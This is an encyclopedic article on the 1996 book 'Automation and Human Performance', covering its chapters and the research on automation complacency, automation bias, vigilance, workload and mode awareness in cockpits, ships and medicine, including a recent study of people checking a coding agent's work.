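# "Automation and Human Performance" (1996), edited by Raja Parasuraman and Mustapha Mouloua

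## The book, its contents and the problem it addressed

*Automation and Human Performance: Theory and Applications* (1996) is a collection of 22 chapters on what happens to people's work when machines do part of it. Raja Parasuraman and Mustapha Mouloua edited the 514-page book, and Lawrence Erlbaum Associates published it in June 1996 in a series called Human Factors in Transportation. Human factors is the study of how people perform with equipment and how to design equipment they can use well. In this field, automation means a machine or program doing all or part of a task that a person did or could do. CRC Press reissued the book as an e-book in January 2018 and as a paperback in December 2019. Both count as the first edition, so a chapter cited as 2018 is work from the mid-1990s.

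Parasuraman, then at the Catholic University of America in Washington, studied attention and how well people monitor machines. In his best-known paper on automation, published a year after the book, he and Riley distinguished the ordinary use of automation from its misuse, meaning relying on it too much. Mouloua organised a conference on automation with Parasuraman in 1994 and later became a professor of psychology at the University of Central Florida, where he has studied topics including mental workload and the performance of older drivers and pilots.

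### From operating to supervising

To climb, a pilot flying by hand raises the nose, watches the altimeter and levels off at the right height. In an automated cockpit, the pilot enters a target altitude and watches while the autopilot flies the climb and levels off. This is supervisory control, in which a person instructs and watches an automated system and steps in when needed. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank modelled it as a person controlling a physical process through a computer. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a short history of the field by people who worked in it, describes their model.

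In a review of cockpit automation research written for the US Air Force, Olson credits automation with improving safety and efficiency but also describes new errors: pilots were confused about which mode the system was in, actions were left undone, and aircraft behaved in ways their crews did not expect.

Some of those errors were fatal. On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot had made opposing control inputs. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, formed a team to study such problems. Its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, is dated 18 June 1996, the same month as the book. The team concluded that the problems were not confined to one aircraft type, manufacturer, airline or region. According to Learmount, who covered the report for the aviation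 press, it found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it worked. They also disagreed about which mode suited which phase of flight, and about whether to switch the automation off when something unusual happened. The team criticised pilots' training, and criticised regulators for having no guidance on cockpit design standards.

Another source of terms was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects pilots' own reports of incidents in the United States. It defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, 2021). This definition places the fault in the pilot's frame of mind, and whether it belongs there is one of the main disagreements among the book's authors.

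### Workload, vigilance and situation awareness

Three more concepts recur in nearly every chapter.

Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited capacity for attention and thought. Designers often justified automation by promising to reduce this workload. But someone in the cockpit has to program the computer, and may have to reprogram it at a bad moment. An accident analysis by the research organisation MITRE reproduces a passage from the FAA team's report in which a captain is busy entering data into the flight management computer while nobody in the cockpit looks outside.

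Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare signals. Its best-known weakness is the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection as a watch goes on. A pilot four hours into a night cruise is more likely to miss a slow drift off altitude than the same pilot after ten minutes. People who do vigilance tasks find them tedious but also rate them as mentally demanding on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on perceived workload. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite the book's chapter on vigilance, by Joel Warm, William Dember and Peter Hancock, among the evidence against the idea that such watching is restful and that people fail at it out of boredom. Grier and colleagues take the ratings to fit the view that watching uses up a person's capacity to process information.

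The crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami on 29 December 1972 also involved failed monitoring, but the cause was distraction rather than a vigilance decrement, which develops over a long, uneventful watch. The crew were preoccupied with landing gear that seemed faulty. A light push on the control wheel disengaged the automatic altitude hold, and the crew did not hear the altitude alert.

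Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what comes next. In a later set of slides, Mica Endsley, who wrote the book's chapter on the subject, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. Endsley lists as a possible cause that the crew set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the autopilot was descending nearly four times as fast as the crew believed, since an angle of 3.3 degrees at 145 knots, a plausible approach speed, means a descent of about 850 feet per minute.

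In his part of the history by Hancock and colleagues, Christopher Wickens describes how the field has usually connected these ideas. As a machine does more, performance in routine conditions improves and the operator's workload drops. The operator's awareness also drops, because the operator checks less and because people remember actions less well when they did not generate them. The operator is therefore slower or worse at stepping in when the automation fails. Wickens calls this scheme elegant and perhaps too simple. He and his colleagues reported in 2010 that a higher degree of automation did not always worsen responses to failures. He suggests that intuitive displays and training for the unexpected may protect operators.

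The workload part of the scheme is doubtful as well. Scerbo and Mouloua (1999), in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, list increased mental workload among the frequent results of automation, alongside reduced awareness and poorer monitoring. On a single flight, automation could reduce workload in cruise and increase it when air traffic control changes the route shortly before landing, and an average over the whole flight would hide the difference.

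### The editors' complaint and their premise

By the mid-1990s many people were studying these problems, but Parasuraman and Mouloua complained that researchers in separate domains had little contact with one another, even where a principle found in one domain might apply in another. They also thought that, with a few exceptions, the work had too little theory. Their premise was that general principles hold across the cockpit, the operating theatre and the control room, so a broad approach starting from theory would help designers of present and future systems.

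There was already some evidence for this. David Woods of Ohio State University and his colleagues had studied pilots, anaesthetists, process plant operators and space flight controllers. In the book's opening chapter, *Decomposing Automation*, Woods (1996) reports similar breakdowns in coordination between people and machines in aviation and in anaesthesia. He also borrows the aviation researcher Earl Wiener's list of the questions people most often ask about an automated system: what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. But both fields have highly trained staff, long quiet stretches and very little time when something goes wrong, so agreement between them supports a general principle less strongly than agreement between aviation and factory inspection would.

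### The four parts

The order of the chapters follows the premise, with theory first and the separate industries toward the end. Parasuraman and Mouloua gave four chapters to "Theories and Major Concepts". Woods describes how automation changes a workplace. Victor Riley examines when operators rely on automation, and Mark Scerbo discusses adaptive automation, in which tasks pass between person and machine during operation. John Flach and Kevin Bennett offer a theory of how displays should represent the system an operator controls.

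The eight chapters of the second part, on the assessment of human performance, take up one aspect of the operator's work at a time:

- Parasuraman, Mouloua, Robert Molloy and Brian Hilburn on the monitoring of automated systems
- Barry Kantowitz and John Campbell on pilot workload
- Arthur Kramer, Leonard Trejo and Darryl Humphrey on bodily measures of workload, which an adaptive system might use to decide when to help
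- Endsley on situation awareness
- Warm, Dember and Hancock on vigilance and workload
- Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka on people who make decisions with automated aids
- Bruce Coury and Ralph Semmel on supervisory control and intelligent interfaces
- Clint Bowers, Randall Oser, Eduardo Salas and Janis Cannon-Bowers on teams

The third part, "Applications", also has eight chapters. Three are about aviation: Nadine Sarter on cockpit automation; William Rogers, Paul Schutte and Kara Latorella on how crews manage faults; and David Hopkin and John Wise on air traffic control. Hancock, Parasuraman and Evan Byrne cover cars, and John Lee and Thomas Sanquist cover ships. The other three chapters fall outside transport, the subject of the series. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and their colleagues write on decision support in medicine, Colin Drury on quality control and maintenance, and Najmedin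 Meshkati on oil and gas pipelines.

Two essays on future trends close the book. Sheridan speculates about future relations between people and automation, and Hancock, in "Teleology for Technology", considers the purposes technology should serve.

### Three views of the same failures

The authors agreed that people and automation often fail when working together, but disagreed about where to look for the cause. Three views appear in the chapters, although the editors did not divide the book that way and some authors, including Endsley, hold more than one.

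Parasuraman and his co-authors on monitoring, Riley, and Mosier and Skitka focused mainly on the operator's attention and trust, and much of their work was experimental. On this view, people who supervise a machine that almost always works check it too seldom, or accept its advice instead of looking for themselves. Woods, Sarter, and Flach and Bennett focused on the machine's design. Woods in particular held that operators lose track of automation because it gives them poor feedback about what it is doing. Scerbo and others who worked on adaptive automation wanted to change how control is divided between person and machine, since a fixed assignment of tasks can leave a person out of the work for too long.

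The views lead to different remedies. In the Nagoya crash, the crew and autopilot acted against each other. An investigator could recommend training pilots to check the autopilot's mode, adding a display that makes the conflict obvious, or setting a rule for which of the two yields to the other. These recommendations are compatible, but an airline can carry out only the first without the manufacturer.

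### The book's place in the field

The book belongs to a series of conferences and volumes by overlapping groups of people. Mouloua and Parasuraman held the first conference in 1994 and published its papers that year as *Human Performance in Automated Systems: Current Research and Trends*. Bennett and Flach (1994) contributed a chapter, *When Automation Fails*. The second conference was in Cocoa Beach, Florida, in March 1996, a few months before the book came out, and led to Mouloua and Koonce (1997), *Human-Automation Interaction*. Sheridan gave the keynote, and Parasuraman contributed a paper on the "use and abuse" of automation. The third was in Norfolk, Virginia, in March 1998. Scerbo and Mouloua published its proceedings the following year, with papers by Woods, Sarter, Warm, Dember, Endsley, Hancock and several other contributors to the book. The series continued until at least 2004,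 when Vincenzi, Mouloua and Hancock (2004) edited *Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation*.

Chaparro (1997) reviewed the book in the journal *Contemporary Psychology* in November. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Academies panel's report on human factors in air traffic control, cited the chapters by Kantowitz and Campbell and by Warm and his colleagues among the main reviews of research on workload. That judgment was not entirely independent, because Parasuraman co-edited the panel's reports.

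In October 2019, four years after Parasuraman's death, CRC Press published a two-volume successor, *Human Performance in Automated and Autonomous Systems* (Mouloua and Hancock, 2019). Libraries catalogue it as a first edition, but the publication list of SA Technologies, Endsley's company, gives her chapter in it as part of the second edition of *Automation and Human Performance*. The contents largely support that description. Ten of the 22 chapters from 1996 have a clear counterpart in the successor. Five have one only in the volume on theory and methods, four only in the volume on practical issues, and Hancock's essay on teleology has one in both.

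| 1996 chapter | 2019 counterpart |
|---|---|
| Scerbo, "Theoretical Perspectives on Adaptive Automation" | Scerbo, same title |
| Flach and Bennett, "A Theoretical Framework for Representational Design" | Flach and Bennett, "Why Representations Matter" |
| Parasuraman, Mouloua, Molloy and Hilburn, "Monitoring of Automated Systems" | Mouloua, Ferraro, Parasuraman, Molloy and Hilburn, "Human Monitoring of Automated Systems" |
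| Endsley, "Automation and Situation Awareness" | Endsley, "Human-Automation Interaction and the Challenge of Maintaining Situation Awareness in Future Autonomous Vehicles" |
| Warm, Dember and Hancock, "Vigilance and Workload in Automated Systems" | Szalma and Claypoole, same title with a new subtitle |
| Mosier and Skitka, "Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids: Made for Each Other?" | Mosier and Manzey, "Humans and Automated Decision Aids: A Match Made in Heaven?" |
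| Bowers, Oser, Salas and Cannon-Bowers, "Team Performance in Automated Systems" | Barclay and Bowers, "20 Years of Automation in Team Performance" |
| Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, "Decision Support in Medical Systems" | Guerlain and Smith, same title |
| Meshkati, "Organizational and Safety Factors in Automated Oil and Gas Pipeline Systems" | Meshkati, same title |
| Hancock, "Teleology for Technology" | Hancock, same title |

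The chapters by Woods, Riley and Sarter have no such counterpart. The view about the machine's design therefore lost the most coverage of the three, and only Flach and Bennett from the original group return to it. The aviation chapters of the old third part are also gone, and self-driving cars, robot swarms and phishing now fill much of the space.

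## Why operators miss failures: attention, trust and bias

The chapters on monitoring, vigilance, reliance and decision aids focus mainly on the operator to explain why people miss failures in the machines they supervise. Much of what they describe is now called automation complacency, which means checking an automated system so seldom that its failures are noticed late or not at all. The Aviation Safety Reporting System had defined complacency as a state of mind, but the experimenters tried to measure it through people's behavior.

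### Monitoring while doing other things

An early attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory did not work. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) gave people a simulated air traffic control task and an automated aid that failed twice in two hours, once early and once late. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, reports that participants responded faster to the second failure than to the first, the opposite of what would be expected if they had become complacent.

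In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) thought the reason was that the session was too short and the participants had nothing else to do. Their own experiments used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a simplified flight simulation in which a person tracks a target, manages fuel and monitors gauges. In the first experiment, 24 non-pilots did the tracking and fuel management by hand for four 30-minute sessions, while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

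The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it handled correctly. It was either 87.5% (14 of 16 malfunctions) or 56.25% (9 of 16), according to *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008), a review whose first author had worked on the original study. Reliability stayed at one level throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for the others.

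People detected 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed when its reliability was constant, and 82% when its reliability alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, another 16 people watched only the gauges and caught nearly all the failures, whether reliability changed or not. So the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when tracking and fuel management competed for their attention.

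Prinzel notes that participants did about equally badly at both constant levels of reliability. This does not fit the usual explanation that people stop checking a machine because it nearly always works. A routine that misses seven malfunctions in 16 is plainly unreliable, and the people using it had the most reason to keep looking. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. Prinzel links this to the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form an impression of something when they have no reason to think hard about it, and then fail to revise it. This is possible, but the detection rates alone can't show it, and the groups were small.

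The effect has held up better than its explanation. Singh and colleagues describe a follow-up in which pilots missed failures in much the same way. In another, doubling manual practice from 30 to 60 minutes did not help, and in a third, moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not help either.

Even at the higher level of reliability, though, the routine missed one malfunction in eight, far more than an airline would tolerate. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, gave 36 students just one failure to find. In the group with several tasks to do, 83% detected it under manual control and 58% under automation. Those percentages match 10 and 7 people out of 12, so the difference may be only three people. It is in the same direction as the 1993 result but is much weaker evidence.

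### How much the misses cost

Missing two-thirds of the automation's failures sounds disastrous, but by then the automation has already dealt with most of the malfunctions. Some illustrative arithmetic, which does not come from the book or the experiments, shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the automation's reliability and *d* the share of its failures that the operator detects. The share of malfunctions that either of them catches is then

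*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*

With *r* = 0.88 and *d* = 0.33, the automation and its inattentive supervisor together catch 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.33, or about 0.92, of malfunctions. Suppose a person with the same other tasks but no automation would catch about 0.70. That person would miss about 30 malfunctions in 100, compared with about 8 for the automation and supervisor together.

If *d* stays at 0.33, the two arrangements break even when *r* is about 0.55. That is close to the lower reliability level in the 1993 experiment, where the formula gives 0.71, so on these assumptions those participants would have done about as well with the routine switched off. The participants with alternating reliability score highest, at about 0.95, although their automation handled only 72% of malfunctions on average. This doesn't justify making an aircraft system less reliable, because the formula treats all malfunctions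 as equally serious and leaves out any harm the extra monitoring does to the operator's other work.

Good automation also had a net benefit in experiments on simpler detection tasks. Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's performance, though people did not make the best possible use of them.

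### Watching is demanding work

The people who watched only the gauges did so well that their results seem to conflict with the claim that people monitor poorly even when they have nothing else to do. Singh and colleagues cite the book's chapter on vigilance for that claim. The two findings may be compatible because the tasks differ. Signals in a vigilance experiment are typically rare and often faint, whereas the gauge watchers saw repeated failures in half-hour sessions. A crew's task on a long night flight is more like the vigilance experiment.

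If watching is as demanding as Warm, Dember and Hancock held, then automation that turns a task into watching need not make the work feel easier. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) reported a similar result in a US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Seventeen working aviators completed four trials of about five minutes on MATB-II, a newer version of the simulation. They could switch on automation for any of four tasks whenever they liked, or accept it when prompted. Scores were about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time that automation was on, but aviators who used it more did not find the work less demanding. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it was working well.

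The evidence on workload is mixed. Singh and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration lower after a session with automation than before it. But this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of getting used to the task.

### Trust, workload, risk and self-confidence

Riley's chapter is about the earlier decision of whether to hand the task to the automation at all. Trust is the operator's attitude toward the automation, while reliance is leaving the task to it.

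In Riley's account, trust is only one of the factors that influence whether an operator uses automation. Prinzel's summary of Riley's publications from 1989 to 1996 also lists self-confidence, workload and skill. Risk is another factor. A pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may still fly an approach by hand because the weather is clear and the pilot is confident of doing it well. Another pilot who doubts the autopilot may use it anyway because air traffic control has just changed the runway and there is too much else to do.

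Operators' trust in automation tends to fall after a failure and recover if no more follow, so a long run without trouble may encourage poor monitoring. John Lee and Neville Moray found that operators' use of automation depended on how their trust in it compared with their confidence in doing the job themselves.

An account with this many factors can explain almost any choice after the fact. As Parasuraman and Riley acknowledged in 1997, predicting a choice is harder because the factors interact and people differ a great deal.

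In the Army study, Ranes and colleagues measured the aviators' general inclination to trust automation before the trials and their trust in this particular system after each one. Neither measure predicted how much the aviators used the automation, and neither did its reliability, which was 70% or 90%. They were more likely to accept a prompt, however, when they rated their workload as higher. These results support Riley's view that trust alone does not explain use, and they support including workload in the explanation. They are weaker evidence that trust is irrelevant, because 17 people in five-minute trials had little chance to learn how far they could trust the system. The study also measured how much the aviators used the automation, not whether they noticed when it failed.

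### Following the aid instead of looking

Mosier and Skitka studied automation that gives advice. They used the term "automation bias" for relying on an automated cue or recommendation instead of searching for information oneself. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not signal it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

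A 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues provides the standard example of a commission error. Pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the wrong engine. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist did so, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

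The most detailed figures come from work that Mosier and Skitka did after the chapter. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

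| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than students without it but still did better overall, much as in the arithmetic above. The aid alone was right on 88 events, and adding a student improved that by less than one event. On average, students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors but got about five events wrong that the aid had right. They found the work no easier than students without the aid did.

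Too much trust doesn't seem to explain why the students followed the aid's bad advice, since on average they thought it was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. Trust was still somewhat related to the errors. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid gave wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, while those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more.

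Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students. It made no difference whether they worked alone or in pairs, whether the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction, or whether they were told that they must check. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. This may be because a warning helps people question an instruction they are given, whereas omission errors occur when they are given none.

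Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and defer to the machine anyway. A better display of the gauges might help the first group but do little for the second. They also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in medical work where people had only one task, such as looking for cancer in scans. Divided attention therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although it accounts well for the MATB results.

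### Whether complacency explains anything

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that missing a failure does not prove that someone was checking too little. An operator with several things to watch should look less often at the ones that seldom go wrong. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds in the red. Someone who glanced at it every 20 seconds would miss about half of these events, but that might still be the best way to divide attention if the tracking task needed the rest of it. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often a person should look and then measure how often they do.

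This is a serious problem for the 1993 study, which measured how many failures people detected, but it does not fully explain the study's result. An operator who divided attention sensibly would look most often at the least reliable routine, yet people with the constant 56.25% routine detected failures no better than people with the 87.5% one. Neither sensible sampling nor excessive trust in a reliable machine predicts that.

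Sidney Dekker raised a different objection in one paper with Woods and another with Erik Hollnagel. In *Human Factors and Folk Models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that complacency is a folk label, an everyday word that sounds like an explanation. An investigator learns that a crew missed a warning, concludes that the crew was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason they missed it, an explanation that no evidence could disprove. The criticism is strongest against accident reports and definitions based on self-satisfaction, and weaker against experiments that change one feature of the automation and count what people miss.

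Parasuraman replied in 2008 with Sheridan and Wickens, so contributors to the book were now on both sides of the debate. They defended trust, workload and situation awareness as concepts that are supported by a large body of experiments and that researchers can measure separately from performance. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) gave Moray and Inagaki much of what they had asked for. They tied complacency to monitoring that falls below some standard and observably affects performance, so a missed failure alone is not sufficient evidence of complacency.

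Parasuraman and Manzey also argued that complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately, overlap and that attention is central to both. Both affect experts as well as beginners, and practice does not cure complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey added that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are slightly more hopeful, suggesting that the right training reduces one kind of error without eliminating it.

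### From misuse to AI agents

By then most researchers knew this work through *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997). In that paper, Parasuraman and Riley counted both poor monitoring and biased decisions as misuse, though the book had covered them in separate chapters. They used "disuse" and "abuse" for other kinds of failure.

Disuse means neglecting automation that would help, and its usual cause is false alarms. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm always detects it but also sounds in 1% of normal cases. There will be about ten false alarms for every real one, and the crew will learn to ignore the alarm. The designer may have built a sensitive detector without considering how rare the condition was. Abuse means that designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. Parasuraman and Riley thought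 that abuse could lead to both misuse and disuse, so even the researchers who concentrated on the operator did not blame the operator alone.

Researchers now apply these ideas to people who supervise AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) cites the articles of 1993, 1997 and 2010, but not the 1996 book. In the study, 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, visibly failed basic checks in another third, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the rest. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the remaining cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

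Too little checking was only a small part of the problem. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. The agent was also wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, so participants had little reason to become less vigilant.

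A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

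## Whether the fault lies in the machine's design

When many well-trained people make the same mistake with the same machine, its design is a more likely cause than a lapse they all happened to share. This is the best reason to side with Woods, Sarter, and Flach and Bennett, who looked for the causes of failures in how designers build automation and what it displays to the people supervising it. A design fault would also help explain why practice and instructions helped participants so little in the monitoring experiments.

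Accident statistics are less conclusive. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, cites estimates that human error causes 60% to 80% of aviation accidents, and says that changes in automation led to the shift from mechanical to human causes. But the human share would also grow if engines and other parts broke down less often.

### A package of changes

In his chapter, Woods argues that automating one task also changes the rest of a person's job. He calls new automation "a wrapped package" because one piece of equipment brings many changes.

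Suppose a hospital replaces a drip that nurses adjust by hand with a programmable pump. The nurses no longer regulate the flow, but they have to set up the pump, learn its modes and find their way through its screens. They have to keep track of what the pump is doing as well as how the patient is. If the pump takes its settings from the hospital's records, a typing mistake in another department can now reach the patient. Woods thought that people who promote a new technology tend to underestimate these burdens, which largely determine whether it succeeds.

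Flexible designs can also lead to errors. When designers put many functions on one device, the same control can do different things in different modes. In the Strasbourg crash, the crew may have dialled in an angle of descent while the autopilot was in the mode for a rate of descent.

### Strong, silent, clumsy and difficult to direct

According to Woods, designing automation means designing a team of people and machines, and many automated systems are bad team players. They are strong, in that they can act on their own, and silent, in that they give poor feedback about what they are doing. They are clumsy if they interrupt people or add work at the busiest moments. In Prinzel's example, a co-pilot may have to reprogram the flight computer for a new descent path just when they should be looking out for other aircraft. Systems are difficult to direct if instructing them takes a lot of effort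 when plans change.

An automated system's strength has two parts, autonomy and authority. Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without further input, as when an autopilot follows a programmed route for six hours. Authority is the ability to take control from someone else when the system's own criteria are met, as when a protection system overrides a pilot who raises the nose too far.

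Woods attributed the trouble mainly to automation that combines strength with silence. By silence he meant a lack of observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to turn the data into an understanding of what the automation is doing. Operators of advanced systems were getting more and more data, and usually had everything they needed somewhere in front of them, but it was too hard to interpret. The difficulty varies with the observer and the moment as well as the display. A mode label that is clear in a classroom may be of little use to a pilot who is about to land.

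Poor observability leads to what Woods and Sarter called automation surprises, in which a system does something its supervisor did not expect. Many of these involve indirect mode changes, which the system makes without an immediate instruction, because it has reached a preset target or crossed a safety limit. Here is a simplified example, based on how some airliners of the period worked:

1. The crew are climbing to 5,000 feet. They have entered that altitude as the target, and the autopilot is ready to level off there.
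2. A few hundred feet below the target, the autopilot changes from its climb mode to a capture mode, which gradually flattens the climb. Neither pilot has touched anything. A short label on the instrument panel changes.
3. A pilot who has missed the new label turns a wheel to adjust the rate of climb. In climb mode, this would have kept the target. In capture mode, it cancels the levelling-off and starts a steady climb with no target.
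4. The aircraft climbs through 5,000 feet, possibly toward other traffic.

An autopilot is deterministic, and an engineer can show afterwards that it followed its rules at every step. Anyone who knew exactly how it worked, remembered every earlier instruction and was fully aware of the conditions could predict what it would do. But a pilot has only a few seconds to put all of that together, and some of the instructions may have come from the other pilot. The aircraft can then seem to have a will of its own, which Woods calls perceived animacy. A thermostat also switches itself on and off, but it doesn't seem wilful because it follows one simple rule and the temperature is easy to check.

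Knowing the outcome can affect how investigators assign blame, because they see a chain of predictable steps and may wonder how the crew could have missed them.

### More than one pilot and more than one machine

Sarter's chapter moves from the "individual pilot to multiple agents", in the words of its title. In the example above, either pilot could have turned the wheel, and the other might not have seen it. Woods reports that when people notice something odd in a shared process, they often start by checking what the others have been doing to it. An unexpected turn might be a fault, or the flight computer might be carrying out an instruction that a colleague entered an hour earlier.

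Automation can make such checks harder. Prinzel quotes cockpit observations by Earl Wiener, who found that one pilot had trouble seeing what the other was doing on the flight computer. Some airlines required the captain, or whoever was flying, to approve each entry before it took effect, but this seldom happened, often because that pilot was busy on another page of the same computer. The division of duties between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring also became less clear.

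Prinzel also cites a 1986 finding that inadequate cross-checking by the second crew member caused 26% of aviation accidents, and warns that adaptive automation could raise the figure dramatically. Highly automated cockpits were still fairly new in 1986, so the figure is stronger evidence of the importance of cross-checking than of any harm automation had done to it.

### The promise of less work

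Woods complained that developers justified new systems with claims of reduced workload that often went unexamined. Kantowitz and Campbell's chapter on pilot workload suggests what such an examination should cover. According to Prinzel, they named three key issues in designing advanced automation: who does which task, how naturally the controls match what the displays show, and how well operators understand how the system works.

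The last two can make work harder even when automation has taken over some of the steps. A pilot trying to figure out why the aircraft is slowing may be working hard while appearing to do nothing. So a designer can't show that workload has fallen just by counting the tasks the machine now does.

In a later design standard, the FAA similarly warned that automation meant to reduce workload sometimes increases it, citing the book's chapter on monitoring among other sources. The standard also allows designers to automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing the person's involvement, situation awareness or performance. Few systems would meet this requirement if designers read it literally, since automating a task nearly always reduces someone's involvement in it.

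### At sea and in the blood bank

Lee and Sanquist's chapter is about ships, where Woods's ideas can be tested outside the fields he mainly drew on. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The antenna cable of its satellite navigation receiver had come loose more than a day earlier, and the receiver had switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot kept steering by those estimates. The only signs of the receiver's switch were a brief alarm and a few small letters on its display.

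This was an indirect mode change with very weak feedback, much like those in cockpits. But the officers had also failed to check the ship's position properly against other sources, so the researchers who concentrated on operators could cite the case as evidence for their view too.

Guerlain, Smith and their colleagues, who wrote the chapter on medicine, had studied a remedy in a paper for the 1994 conference. They compared two roles for a computer that helped blood-bank staff identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. The computer could do part of the analysis itself, or follow a person's analysis and comment on apparent mistakes. The second role fits Woods's idea of a team player, because each comment concerns something the person has just done and can easily reconsider. However, the computer can comment only on mistakes it detects, and a busy technologist may assume that no comment means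 no mistake, which would be an omission error of the kind Mosier and Skitka described.

### Displays that show the problem

In their theory of representational design, Flach and Bennett argue that a display should show the structure of the problem, including the operator's goals, the system's limits and how the variables are related, so that operators can see what they would otherwise have to calculate. Suppose a cockpit display gives the fuel in each tank as a number. To find a leak, the pilot has to add the numbers, subtract the total from the fuel at departure and compare the result with what the engines should have burned. If the display plotted actual fuel against expected fuel, the leak would appear as a widening gap.

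An engine display from NASA's Langley Research Center shows how much this kind of design can matter. It showed the engine's current performance alongside what the engine was capable of, and the condition of its components relative to normal. In *A simulation evaluation of the engine monitoring and control system display*, Abbott (1990) tested it with 16 pilots, who detected 100% of failures with the new display and 57% with a conventional electronic one.

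Abbott also concluded from the results that the display would probably reduce pilots' workload. But pilots can prefer a display and detect more failures with it while working just as hard, so this is the sort of claim Woods wanted people to examine. Abbott compared displays and did not test whether pilots would keep looking at them once an automated monitor had taken over the job.

### Whether better feedback removes the failures

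In the 1993 experiment on complacency, the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks, so participants may have missed failures simply because of the layout. *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) tested this by moving the gauges to the centre. Twelve non-pilots each completed four half-hour sessions over two days. The automation was 87.5% reliable throughout for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters disabled it completely.

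The group with constant reliability again monitored poorly, unlike the other group. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman also found no evidence of a trade-off between tasks. This counts slightly against the idea that people were sensibly neglecting the gauges to do better at tracking and fuel management, although a modest trade-off would be hard to detect with six people per group.

*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* reports a similar result from another experiment on layout. Eleven pilots tracked a target, monitored systems and acquired targets. When target acquisition was automated, the experimenters moved its display nearer to the similar monitoring display, farther from it or to a neutral position. The results did not confirm their expectation that the nearer position would help.

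These experiments rule out moving the gauge as an easy remedy, but they hardly test Woods's argument. Observability is mostly about interpretation, and moving a gauge only makes it easier to see.

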